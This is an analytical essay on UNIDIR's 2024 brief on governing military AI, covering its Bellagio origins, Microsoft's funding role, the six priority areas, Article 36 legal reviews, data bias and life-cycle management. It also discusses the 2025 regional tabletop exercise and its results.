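# UNIDIR's 2024 brief on priority areas for governing military AI

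## What the brief is and how its six priorities were chosen

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), by Yasmin Afina and Giacomo Persi Paoli, is a 29-page policy brief from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Afina and Persi Paoli name six areas in which they think governments, companies and researchers should work on rules for military uses of artificial intelligence, and they make thirty recommendations. They wrote the brief between a meeting in Italy in March 2024 and a summit in Seoul on 9–10 September, to help prepare the summit and to give a new discussion group called RAISE a programme of work. The subtitle, *A Multi-stakeholder Perspective on Priority Areas*, distinguishes the brief from Unal and Richard's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of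 the UN Secretariat, published in June.

UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN, based in Geneva. In a 2025 session transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), Afina likened it to a think tank and said it was independent of the Secretariat and dated from 1980. It had 71 staff in 2024 and got 95 per cent of its budget from voluntary funding, according to UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2025). It cannot commit any state to anything. The views in the brief are the authors' own, according to a disclaimer at the front, so they do not commit UNIDIR.

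"AI in the military domain" means every military use of the technology. Examples in *Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) include command and control, decision support, intelligence, logistics, training and cyber operations. Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action, are one part of this domain, and states have no agreed definition of them. States discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose parties meet in a Group of Governmental Experts and decide by consensus. The UN General Assembly's First Committee handles disarmament and international security. Outside the UN, governments held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that until 2023 policymakers had mostly approached military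 AI through autonomous weapons. The wider subject therefore still lacked a developed agenda when Afina and Persi Paoli wrote the brief.

### One meeting at Bellagio

RAISE, the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, began in March 2024, when UNIDIR and Microsoft brought its first participants together at the Bellagio Center in Italy. UNIDIR calls it the UN system's first multi-stakeholder platform on AI in defence and security, meaning that companies, academics and civil society groups take part alongside governments.

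Participants at the meeting were to review how AI was being used in security and defence across sectors and regions, then identify areas in which to develop guidance and policy recommendations. UNIDIR intends RAISE to cover national, environmental and human security eventually. It started with the military domain because governance efforts were already under way there. The Seoul summit was six months away, and a growing number of states were endorsing the political declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States had issued in November 2023.

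By the end of the meeting, participants had identified the six areas and, Afina and Persi Paoli write, agreed on them as a basis for cooperation. Afina and Persi Paoli do not explain how participants reached agreement, how many people attended, which other areas were considered, or whether there was a vote or any disagreement. They also do not separate the participants' recommendations from those they drafted themselves after the meeting. Confidentiality would not explain all these omissions, because Unal and Richard also drew on a closed event, a December 2023 conference in Geneva with a rule against identifying speakers, and still reported around 150 participants and 39 speakers and chairs.

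UNIDIR (2024) describes the participants as "primarily hailing from the industry and the research community, with select government representatives", so the six priorities are not those of governments, even though a UN institute published them. The government representatives were included because of the coming summit. A later page lists the same three groups with government representatives first, which could suggest that governments had a larger role. Neither description mentions civil society. States had their own five regional consultations in 2024, ahead of the Seoul summit, and UNIDIR published the results separately.

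The six areas are decent evidence of what a selected group of specialists thought worth working on in the spring of 2024, but weak evidence of anything beyond that. A different group might well have chosen six others. UNIDIR has used the areas mainly as an agenda for discussion, which needs less backing than a rule does. It announced in *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024) that members would apply them to practical cases in Seoul on 4–6 September, days before the summit, and it later built its 2025 conference in Geneva around them.

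### The case for bringing in companies and researchers

Afina and Persi Paoli devote about two pages to why states should want outsiders involved. They argue that much of the research and investment in military AI is in the private sector, while academics and civil society groups have expertise on its legal and humanitarian effects. They say that evidence from outsiders makes rules workable, and that taking part gives outsiders a reason to support the result. They cite the 2023 *New Agenda for Peace*, in which the UN Secretary-General leaves the decisions to states but asks them to engage industry, academia and civil society when they develop norms on military AI through a multilateral process.

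The claim about who has the expertise is hard to dispute. *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance* (Ganeeva, 2026), a conference paper on Microsoft's dealings with Israel, describes a three-year, $133 million contract that the Israeli military signed with the company in 2021. Michael Karimian of Microsoft, a member of RAISE, argued in the 2025 session that companies are often the first to encounter a system's weaknesses because they build it. But their knowledge is limited. Ganeeva also cites Microsoft's May 2025 statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. In a war, that use is a large part of what a regulator would want to know about.

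UNIDIR staff also sometimes draw more from the premise than it supports. In UN News's *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025), Gosia Loy, the institute's co-deputy head, called it "absolutely indispensable" to have the tech community engaged from the outset in designing the frameworks that will govern AI. A company's knowledge of how a system works is a good reason for governments to question the company closely, but a weaker reason to let it help choose the questions, as participants did at Bellagio.

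Outside evidence plausibly improves rules, and RAISE members have supplied examples. Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out in the 2025 session that testing a system far from where people will use it leaves out the local conditions that decide whether it works. A diplomat drafting a testing requirement could miss that. But Afina and Persi Paoli overstate the point when they write that multi-stakeholder input "ensures" feasible and sustainable solutions, because no consultation can guarantee that. The evidence most useful to rule-makers may also be what companies have most reason to withhold. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, another member, doubted in the same session that companies would open their algorithms to inspection, since they guard their core technology as intellectual property.

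The promise of buy-in looks weakest. Afina and Persi Paoli predict that companies which take part "will affirm their commitment to responsible innovation". UNIDIR has since tried something similar with the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies that it is developing with the UN human rights office. It launched the proposal at the February 2026 REAIM summit, according to its *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026). UNIDIR names three contributors, Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and all three also have people on RAISE's public list. Participation does seem to lead to more participation, but UNIDIR adds that contributing implies no endorsement and entails no binding commitment.

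The same is true of states. The outcome document of the 2026 summit, available on the website of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, identifies REAIM's multistakeholder character as its added value. Ermert reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that only 35 of 80 states signed the summit's recommendations.

### Microsoft as partner and funder

Microsoft co-founded RAISE, helps to fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the brief, and sells cloud and AI services to armed forces. It therefore has a commercial interest in how military AI is governed. Afina and Persi Paoli disclose the funding on the brief's second page, where they thank Microsoft and eight governments.

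Microsoft gave UNIDIR $215,000 in 2024, according to UNIDIR's accounts, which was under 2 per cent of the institute's $12.7 million in voluntary contributions. The Republic of Korea, which hosted the Seoul summit, gave $470,000. In 2025, UNIDIR records, Microsoft gave $250,000 out of about $11.1 million. These small shares probably understate the company's weight in this area of UNIDIR's work. Microsoft's gift made up about three-quarters of what UNIDIR's nine private and other non-state donors gave in 2024, and 59 per cent of all donor revenue that year was tightly earmarked, or tied to specified purposes. Microsoft's share of the RAISE budget would be a better measure, but the accounts do not list it separately. In the 2025 session He remarked that RAISE faced funding problems and called for others to bring resources, and a project in that position depends heavily on its founding partner.

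There appears to be no published criticism of the brief itself. Critics have focused on the companies' wider role. Before RAISE existed, Chatham House's *How to deal with military AI’s Oppenheimer moment* (2023) argued for holding companies accountable so that they do not put profit ahead of law and ethical standards, and proposed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as one model. An essay on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024), lists the producers' "financial ethos" among the obstacles to governing military AI.

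Ganeeva comes closest, because she names RAISE. Ganeeva, who worked for Microsoft until 2021, argues that the company "institutionalizes its influence" through partnerships of this kind and that it favours soft law (non-binding principles and standards) over formal treaties. But Ganeeva also concludes that Microsoft has limited influence over what a powerful state client does with its products. If both points are right, the bigger problem with RAISE may be that Microsoft gains standing by discussing rules that don't affect how its products are used on the battlefield, rather than that it writes the rules.

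The tilt towards soft law may show in the brief itself, where Afina and Persi Paoli mostly recommend studies, guidelines, standards and platforms for dialogue. They mention a treaty once, as an option "should there be appetite". A software company could accept most of these recommendations, but so could anyone who had watched the CCW talks go on for years without producing a treaty, so the overlap with companies' interests proves little. Some of the recommendations would also burden companies, including mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement, and consequences for irresponsible behaviour.

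UNIDIR can reply by pointing to the people involved. Its *RAISE* page lists 26 names, including two from Microsoft and others from Tsinghua University, the Diplomatic Academy of Russia, the ICRC and the UN human rights office. One American company would have a hard time steering that group. However, the list is more varied by country than by outlook. Two members are listed with posts in a national ministry, one Dutch and one Kenyan, and no disarmament campaign group appears. Some members have chosen to stay unlisted, and the page does not show which of the 26 were at Bellagio.

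UNIDIR also states that taking part in RAISE implies no specific position on security and defence issues. A Russian academic or a Red Cross adviser can therefore join without seeming to endorse whatever the group produces, and nobody can cite their membership as support for the six areas.

### The six areas

Afina and Persi Paoli number the areas without saying that the order is a ranking.

| Area | What the authors ask for | Recommendations |
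|---|---|---|
| 1. Building a knowledge base | Shared reference works on terms and risks, to show where states agree and differ | 4 |
| 2. Trust building | Grounds for trust between states, in the technology, and in the people who make and use it | 7 |
| 3. The human element | A clearer account of what people do at each stage of a system's life, with the training and money to support it | 5 |
| 4. Data practices | Research, standards and repeated legal checks for the data behind military systems | 6 |
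| 5. Life cycle management | Policies that follow a system from design and purchase through to retirement | 4 |
| 6. Destabilization | Study of how AI could upset international security, and norms of behaviour to limit the damage | 4 |

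## The three governance priorities: shared knowledge, trust and the human element

The first three areas in the brief concern what states and companies would need before they could agree on rules: a common vocabulary, some trust, and a clearer idea of what people should do when a machine does part of the work. Much of the evidence on later progress comes from Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), which reports on five regional consultations that UNIDIR facilitated in 2025. At these consultations, companies, academics and civil society groups discussed the three areas in separate sessions because UNIDIR regards them as the brief's governance themes. Afina mostly attributes views to "a number of participants", so her report is a good guide to the arguments people made but not to how many people held each view.

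### Shared knowledge without shared definitions

Afina and Persi Paoli think states will never agree on universal definitions in this field, and that endless argument over them can hold up all other work. The CCW talks had this problem in their early years. The differences come from each state's strategy, values, legal tradition and history, so drafting won't remove them.

So the brief proposes recording the differences instead. UNIDIR would write and keep updating a "living" lexicon of how various states, agencies and legal instruments use words such as "autonomy", "automation" and "control". It would also keep a living taxonomy of risks, harms and concerns from different regions. It would use both to map where states agree and disagree, and to identify which subjects look promising for an international agreement and which need more work or belong at national level. The area's last recommendation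 asks states, companies and foundations to fund this work, with seed money in 2024–2025.

UNIDIR published a similar lexicon for outer space security in 2023 and later put it online. UNIDIR says that project aimed to show differences in meaning rather than impose fixed definitions. More than two years after the brief, UNIDIR does not appear to have published an equivalent for AI. Its list of AI publications from March 2025 to February 2026 does not include one. Participants in the 2025 consultations were also still asking for "targeted lexicons" across languages and sectors, which suggests they did not already have one.

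Other organisations have produced partial versions. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives American experts' definitions and has a Chinese counterpart, prepared through an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University, but it covers only those two countries. The *Lexicon* from the Centre for International Law at RRU, an Indian university, documents what states mean by key terms, but only in the CCW talks.

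UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) set out a taxonomy of risks five months before the Bellagio meeting. Afina and Persi Paoli later promised a version that would reflect different regions' priorities and change over time. It does not seem to exist yet, though the consultations supplied much of the material. States named nine broad groups of risk, from cyber threats to their own limited capacity, and weighted them differently. African states concentrated on armed groups acquiring AI, while several states in West Asia and the Middle East worried most about its connection with nuclear weapons.

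Work on identifying where views agree and differ has progressed further. In 2025 UNIDIR published a background paper on how international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs armed conflict, applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems. All the views it surveyed accept that IHL applies, but they differ in form and content. Afina found disagreement even about the word "responsible". Some states, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, object to describing greater lethality as an opportunity for "responsible" AI. Others think modern warfare makes it responsible to pursue the technology, provided they respect international law. The meaning of "military domain" is also unclear, since some Latin American armed forces build airports and some participants wondered whether an army's office software counts.

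A lexicon could help readers compare these positions, but it would not bring them closer. As the RRU Centre for International Law points out, differing interpretations often reflect states' positions and strategic preferences. A government that reads "autonomous" narrowly may be trying to keep its own weapons outside a future rule, and probably understands the other readings. The lexicon would help most where people misunderstand each other, as engineers and diplomats might. That would still be useful, and a lexicon is cheap compared with most of what the brief proposes, so its absence is a little surprising.

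Participants in the 2025 round tables wanted a collection of real cases of military AI use. They recognized that it would be hard to assemble because armed forces and companies keep such information secret, and nobody has settled how much they should share. Some warned that gaps in knowledge could leave countries over-dependent on the AI they buy.

### Three kinds of trust

Afina and Persi Paoli distinguish trust in and among states, trust in the technology and trust in people. States would build trust in each other by exchanging practices and adopting confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, that make each side's behaviour less alarming to the other. Trust in the technology means confidence that a system is reliable and predictable, and will remain so when a force uses it in the intended operation. Trust in people covers the operator and the commander's intentions, as well as developers,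 testers, auditors and vendors.

Using "trust" for all of these hides a difference. More trust between rival states is nearly always good, but more trust in a machine is good only if the machine is reliable. Afina and Persi Paoli warn about over-reliance in discussing the human element. Yet they also want to highlight "success stories", such as AI that monitors unexploded munitions. Doing so could encourage over-reliance unless somebody publicises the failures too.

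The brief makes seven recommendations. Three are fairly uncontroversial: incentives for companies and militaries to comply with agreed norms, closer alignment of public and private rules (including mutual recognition of regulations), and dialogue between sectors. UNIDIR has acted on the last of these by running a tabletop exercise at each 2025 consultation, in which participants played officials with two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict. The other four, on red lines, legal interpretation, technical requirements and verification, are harder to carry out.

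UNIDIR has also worked on trust among states. Its *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (July 2024) offers a framework based on other fields and on the views of a range of states. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) looks for lessons in the norms states have developed for cyberspace.

Round-table participants thought people should first identify the sources of distrust, such as the possibility that a company might sell the same capability to an adversary. They suggested that contract clauses could forbid this, case by case. Some also wanted states to set aside their strategic cultures and historical experiences when they talk. That seems optimistic, because history is a large part of the distrust in a region like South Asia. Other participants replied that political will remains essential.

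### Red lines and general intelligence

A red line is a use of AI that states agree to rule out. Afina and Persi Paoli want red lines to go beyond uses that are already unlawful and address "worries and concerns". These include future scenarios with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. But they want red lines to be "evidence-based" and free of "exaggerated fears", and they expect detailed, specific knowledge to limit those fears.

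Satisfying both demands is hard. Nobody can have direct evidence of how armed forces will use a system before it exists, so a strict test would let states draw the line only after someone had built it. Afina and Persi Paoli do not say how much evidence would be enough, or who would decide that a fear was exaggerated. They have good reason to be cautious, because a ban based on a vague fear would be difficult to apply. But any government or company that dislikes a limit could easily use the same standard to object to it.

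One way around the problem is to tie the red line to a decision instead of a level of machine intelligence. In a November 2024 declaration, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Participants in the round tables called this "low-hanging fruit" that other nuclear-armed states could adopt. Such a commitment makes sense however capable AI becomes, but it covers only one kind of decision and is hard for outsiders to check. SIPRI records growing support in the LAWS talks for a two-tier approach that would prohibit some systems outright.

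UNIDIR does not seem to have published a list of red lines. Such a list would have an audience, because several states at the 2025 consultations called the risks of AGI and of AI agents a national priority.

### Turning law into technical requirements

Afina and Persi Paoli want each state to publish its position on how international law applies to military AI. They also want a manual that sets out the possible interpretations. They pay particular attention to predictability. Under international humanitarian law, attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and take precautions to limit harm. A commander makes these judgements before an attack and can't make them properly without a fair idea of what the system will do.

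Progress has been partial. UNIDIR's 2025 work on interpreting IHL dealt with LAWS, a small part of the military domain. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security and Defence* (2026) covers legal, technical and political considerations, but a national strategy is not a legal position. Participants in the consultations still wanted clarity on how the law applies. Some governments have acted on their own, and one has set up a unit in its armed forces to ensure that their use of AI complies with IHL.

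The next recommendation is to translate legal and ethical duties into technical requirements and collect them in guidelines for engineers. The tabletop exercise produced good examples. A system could be designed not to operate in zones around protected sites. Decision-support software, which advises commanders, could display the expected collateral damage and the presence of civilians. If it showed a "success rate", it could also show how the developer defined success and which data the rate was based on.

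An engineer could build and test all of these, but the method suits definite rules better than judgement. No software threshold can settle whether civilian deaths would be excessive, because the answer depends on the military advantage of the particular attack. At most, a requirement can ensure that the commander sees the relevant facts. Even this would be an improvement, because participants questioned whether developers know much about the legal obligations of the states they sell to. UNIDIR is addressing that gap through its voluntary framework for industry.

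### Verifying secret software

Afina and Persi Paoli also recommend mechanisms for monitoring, evaluation, enforcement and verification. States might agree internationally on technical parameters and benchmarks, then apply them domestically. The recommendation does not address secrecy, although armed forces classify their systems and companies protect their code.

In the tabletop exercise, participants chose the three safeguards they would prioritise for each system from a list of ten. Independent third-party review got at most 4.5 per cent of the votes for any system in Africa and 1.1 per cent in the Asia-Pacific, but reached 16.1 per cent in Europe and North America for the decision-support system. Participants saw that an outside reviewer would bring expertise and public legitimacy, but they worried about confidentiality. They suggested vetting the reviewer, giving the job to another government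 or parliamentary body, or finding technical ways to protect secrets.

Those remedies could plausibly work within one country, where inspectors with security clearance can examine code that the public never sees. They are harder to apply between rival states. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone looks the same before and after a software update, and its owner could load different software once the inspector has left. States could more realistically check whether other governments review their systems, test them against agreed benchmarks and report accidents, though this would fall well short of verifying what the software does. The round tables' proposals for hotlines and shared incident reports are similarly modest.

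### The case for repeated legal reviews

Under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds only parties to the protocol, which the United States has never ratified. But Afina notes that a number of states outside the protocol report carrying out such reviews.

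Afina and Persi Paoli argue that a single review may not be enough for AI, because "the way it acts can change". They link repeated reviews to the duty to respect and ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. This duty also binds states outside the protocol, but it does not mention weapons reviews, so it is a weaker basis for requiring them. They are also inconsistent about how strong the case for repetition is. They write in their box on legal reviews that it "may be necessary", but under data practices they write that single reviews "will not be sufficient" because AI systems, particularly those that use reinforcement learning, are "ever-learning".

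In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives rewards for good results and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Afina and Persi Paoli give the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that in October 2015 became the first to beat a professional Go player. AlphaGo had developed its strategy by playing against itself.

AlphaGo is a poor example of a system that keeps changing in use, because it learned during training and its neural networks stayed fixed while it played a match. A system trained by reinforcement learning need not keep learning after deployment. Many deployed models are fixed between updates, and armed forces have good reason to prefer this, since otherwise the system in the field might not be the one they tested.

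Afina and Persi Paoli's argument holds for systems that learn in use. For other systems, there are different and probably better reasons to repeat the review. A supplier's update can alter behaviour that the lawyers approved. New data can reach the system from sensors or intelligence files that nobody considered in the first review. A force may take a model that worked well at sea and use it in a city. Operators may also check the system's advice less carefully as they get used to it.

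When a review should be repeated depends on why it is needed. A fixed schedule would make sense if systems learned constantly. If the need comes mainly from updates, new data and new settings, the review should follow the change, because an annual review could come eleven months after a dangerous update. Regular reviews would still help catch gradual changes that nobody reports. Some updates may also in effect create a new weapon, in which case Article 36 arguably already requires a new review.

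One of the ten safeguards in the tabletop exercise was a contract clause requiring regular legal reviews. These were its shares of the votes:

| Region | Electronic warfare | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 13.3% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| Asia-Pacific | 14.7% | 6.5% | 17.9% |
| Europe and North America | 23.3% | 15.6% | 16.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.5% |
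| West Asia and the Middle East | 3.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |

Each participant had three votes, so a safeguard that everybody chose would get a third of the total. On that basis, about half the participants in every region wanted legal reviews for decision-support software. Some explained that such software can affect how commanders apply IHL and have direct consequences for civilians. The numbers are rough, since the percentages for Europe and North America and for Latin America are consistent with only about ten voters in each group. Afina warns against treating the results as regional positions.

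Participants agreed most about reviewing decision-support software, though it is the system least clearly covered by Article 36. Software that only gives advice is not obviously a weapon, or a means or method of warfare.

### The human element

The best-known phrase in this debate is "meaningful human control", which became prominent in the CCW talks. Other common terms are a human "in the loop", who approves each action, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. States have not agreed on what any of these terms requires. Afina and Persi Paoli prefer "the human element", which covers people's roles from a system's design to its retirement.

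The wider term is meant to cover what happens before the moment of decision. An interface determines what an operator can see and override. Training affects whether the operator understands the system's limits and the legal issues it raises. Developers also automate parts of their own work, which might reduce harmful bias but can weaken oversight. People may also come to rely on a system too much. Participants in the consultations similarly asked whether "pressing a button" could count as meaningful human involvement. A person who has only seconds to approve a recommendation and no means of questioning it has little control in practice.

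But if training and interface design both count as the human element, a government can claim to have respected it while removing people from the decision to attack. Afina and Persi Paoli set no minimum level of human involvement. They leave that to one of two proposed studies, which would examine the levels of human oversight, supervision and control that IHL and human rights law require in uses such as targeting.

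The other study would examine how people improve or worsen a system's performance and where they can best intervene. It would collect good practices and "deflection practices", presumably ways of shifting responsibility elsewhere, and consider the possible effects of AGI. UNIDIR does not appear to have published either study.

The brief discusses money more under the human element than elsewhere in the first three areas. Afina and Persi Paoli admit that attention to the human element can add "tremendous cost" and that some states may be unable to afford it. They want buyers and developers to budget for it throughout the life cycle and to see investment in training for operators and commanders. They also propose a global network of scientists and experts to develop affordable tools, including test beds and sandboxes, which are controlled environments for trying out a system safely. The network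 would work on biased data and risks to civilians without duplicating what existing standards bodies do.

The closest thing to this network so far is the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR launched in 2026 for research, dialogue and capacity-building. That work is different from making technical tools, and a country that can't afford its own test bed would still need one.

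The 2025 round tables concluded that the right human role depends on the application, and participants contrasted decision-support systems with cyber operations. The contrast is sensible. Requiring a person to approve every step of a cyber defence might make it too slow to work. With decision support, a person already makes the decision and needs the time and information to reject bad advice. Participants also found that lawyers, engineers and policymakers mean different things by "the human element", so the broader term also lacks an agreed definition.

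Some participants pointed to rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force. These rules regulate human behaviour rather than technology, and militaries have long experience of writing them. Others wanted users to learn how systems fail as well as how they work, and asked for more attention to the people the systems affect. Human involvement does not always improve military action, as participants also noted, so adding a person is not a safeguard in itself.

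AI agents make the question harder. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) describes them as systems that pursue objectives and take actions on their own, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as working "with minimal human supervision". The 2024 brief does not discuss them specifically. UNIDIR has since examined their capabilities, risks and possible safeguards in *Agentic AI and International Security* (November 2026).

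A person may give an agent a goal and never see many of the steps it takes. Approving each action then becomes impractical, so human control depends more on setting limits beforehand, monitoring the agent, and being able to stop it. Round-table participants proposed kill switches and alerts for when an agent departs from its expected performance. They also discussed "failing gracefully", as a phone does when it overheats and turns itself off. This matters because a sudden stop can also be dangerous, for instance if the agent is flying a drone over a town.

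## The three technical priorities: data, life cycle and destabilization

Afina describes the brief's other three areas as more technical. This is true of data practices and life cycle management but less true of destabilization, which covers arms races and disinformation as much as engineering. UNIDIR returned to all three at its March 2025 conference in Geneva, and *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) summarizes what speakers there said about the technology. Much of the material is practitioners' experience, so it is better evidence of where problems arise than of how common they are.

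### Data practices

Much of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from its training data. Afina and Persi Paoli therefore want to know where the data came from, who bought or transferred it, how people cleaned and labelled it, and what they used it for. They worry most about bias. They also worry that nobody may be able to explain why a system gave a particular answer, and that companies may sell off-the-shelf products trained on data that doesn't suit the buyer's circumstances.

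The brief's main example of bias is the carrying of weapons, which means different things in different cultures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system follows the rule "armed means fighter" and its camera detects weapons perfectly. In region A, 100 people are armed and 90 of them are fighters, so the rule mislabels 10 civilians, or 10 per cent of armed people. In region B, farmers and shopkeepers routinely carry rifles, so 1,000 people are armed and only 100 are fighters. There the same rule mislabels 900 civilians, or 90 per cent of armed people.

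Neither a better camera nor more data from region A would help. A developer who tested the system in region A could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy, and a buyer in region B could not see the problem from that figure. Training the system on data from both regions would not solve the problem either. Together, the regions have 190 fighters among 1,100 armed people, so the system might treat any armed person as about 17 per cent likely to be a fighter, which is far too low for region A and still too high for region B.

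The rule would be bad even in region A. Under international humanitarian law, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Local data can show how strong a rifle is as evidence about its owner, but cannot settle whether an attack is lawful.

Buyers may struggle to get local data. African participants in the 2025 consultations said it was scarce, and Afina reports that most of the states consulted expected to buy their systems abroad. These states are the most likely to end up in region B's position.

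Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry told the Geneva conference that data governance takes roughly 80 per cent of the effort of making an AI system work. The Dutch armed forces let each command govern its own data within a central framework, reasoning that a system's users are best placed to do so. But their experience shows how easily the use of AI can outpace policy. Tens of thousands of Dutch military personnel had started using public chatbots that were unsuitable for sensitive information, which prompted the development of a version cut off from the internet.

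Afina and Persi Paoli recommend a study of existing practices and a clearer division of duties between public bodies and companies. They also want verifiable standards for disclosing where data came from and how it was collected, processed and stored. Even a short statement of where and when a developer gathered its data would warn the buyer in region B, and it need not reveal many secrets. Verifying the statement would be harder, because the data may be classified or commercially valuable.

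The brief also proposes a platform on which states and companies would coordinate their work on military data. Members could share methods for human verification of raw data and test its quality in sandboxes. No separate platform of this kind seems to exist, though RAISE and the Geneva conference have both covered data among other subjects.

The brief recommends human rights impact assessments, which are broader than a review of whether a state may lawfully use a weapon. They would cover how building and running the system affects people, including those far from any fighting. Afina and Persi Paoli mention privacy and the "chilling impact" on expression and association. If people believe that an army is collecting their messages, they may stop speaking freely or joining groups. The assessments, like the legal reviews, would be repeated.

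The legal basis for this is that human rights law applies in peace and in war, a position that Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) extends to AI's entire life cycle. Governments disagree about where that law applies, and the United States and Israel have long disputed that their obligations under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights apply to their forces abroad. Afina and Persi Paoli also list the European Union's AI Act among the frameworks to consider, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it can serve only as a model for governing them.

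An assessment would be most useful for data collected for one purpose and then used for another. Afina and Mannsperger point out that existing frameworks have not systematically addressed which peacetime data about soldiers and civilians may be used by armed forces in a conflict. People who gave a government their data for administrative reasons have not agreed to its use in choosing targets.

The last data recommendation concerns privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people train or audit a model while limiting what they see of the underlying data. In federated learning, for example, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Such methods could ease the conflict between secrecy and inspection. Frontline forces can also use them to train AI locally without exposing their location data. But keeping data private does not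 make it representative, so region A's data would be just as misleading in region B.

### From design to retirement

The Geneva conference found no agreed list of the stages in an AI system's life. This matters because different organisations usually design, buy, test, use and retire a system, and each can assume that a problem is someone else's responsibility. The brief's concerns could arise, for example, if a small army bought surveillance software for its drones from a foreign company.

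The company first has to decide how much legal and ethical protection to build in. Afina and Persi Paoli accept that this adds time and cost, but argue that irresponsible suppliers will lose customers, because states don't want products that put them in breach of the law. This argument works only if buyers can tell which suppliers are responsible. David Sully of Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, argued in Geneva that far more people know how to build AI than how to find out when it will fail. Advai helped fund the conference and has a commercial interest in this claim, but participants in the regional consultations also said that some states lack the resources to assess these systems independently.

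The army would need to test whether the drone software meets the maker's claims (reliability), handles inputs unlike its training data (robustness) and withstands deliberate attacks (security). The software could recognize trucks well in the company's trials and still fail in snow or when an enemy disguises a truck.

Afina and Persi Paoli single out procurement as a key point for intervention and want guidelines on what buyers and suppliers owe each other, from development to after-sales support. The buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Afterwards, it may depend on the supplier for updates, training and repairs. Participants in the consultations wanted states to run or approve their own tests and to keep maintenance in-house where possible, but many poorer countries could not afford all of this.

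Next, the army has to connect the software to its older radios, databases and vehicles without opening new routes for attackers. Afina and Persi Paoli call for backups where a system is too critical to fail, and they expect integration to be harder with off-the-shelf and open-source products. Arnaud Valli of the defence company Comand AI warned in Geneva that when an army combines AI systems from several makers, commanders may no longer understand what the combined system is doing, even if each part passed its tests. Small failures of coordination can be serious. Another presentation described a financial firm that installed a software update on seven of its eight servers and suffered a catastrophic failure within 45 minutes.

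The brief gives retirement particular attention because it "remains much underexplored". An owner might sell an old system just to get rid of it, with no control over where it goes. The next user might also not know how the previous one used or adjusted it. If the small army had tuned its software in region A and then sold it to a buyer in region B, the new owner would inherit the armed-civilian error without any warning. Afina and Persi Paoli therefore want transparency about past use, and shared procedures for identifying ageing systems and managing or replacing them, for example through export controls.

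These procedures would be harder to write for software than for tanks. A state can scrap a drone and still have copies of the model that guided it, and proving that every copy has been deleted is nearly impossible. Afina and Mannsperger add that a retired system's logs may contain sensitive records of past attacks that investigators need later. Wiping the logs to protect those records would destroy the evidence. A sensible rule would probably require the seller to hand the logs to a secure archive before transferring anything else.

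The end of the life cycle has received somewhat more attention since 2024. The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report acknowledged it, and in REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), states at the A Coruña summit took note of a call for oversight throughout the life cycle. Afina and Mannsperger still judge that this stage gets the least attention "by some distance".

### The choices buyers made in the tabletop exercise

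UNIDIR ran its 2025 tabletop exercise at consultations in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York between May and December. The three systems on offer were an electronic warfare capability that disrupts or protects radio and radar signals, a swarm of uncrewed surveillance vehicles, and decision-support software.

Decommissioning, one of the ten safeguards, drew few votes, although Afina and Persi Paoli had described attention to the end of life as "critical". The scenario probably explains part of this, since an official buying equipment in an escalating conflict has little reason to use one of three choices on what happens to that equipment years later.

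Independent third-party review also received few votes in several regions, largely because of worries about confidentiality. The votes reflect priorities, so a low share does not mean people thought a safeguard was useless. Someone could consider decommissioning essential and still rank it fourth. But real buyers have limited time and money, and may also give it low priority. The practical answer is to put retirement terms into standard contracts before a crisis. This looks feasible, since companies and governments typically negotiate contracts for dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military uses) in peacetime.

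### Guidelines for companies and governments

UNIDIR has followed up on procurement and life cycle policy with two sets of guidelines, one for companies and one for states. Its proposed industry framework is meant to cover design choices, data practices, testing and support after deployment. It would give companies a common baseline for responsible conduct and show governments what to expect when buying from or working with them. UNIDIR plans to base it on international law and draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

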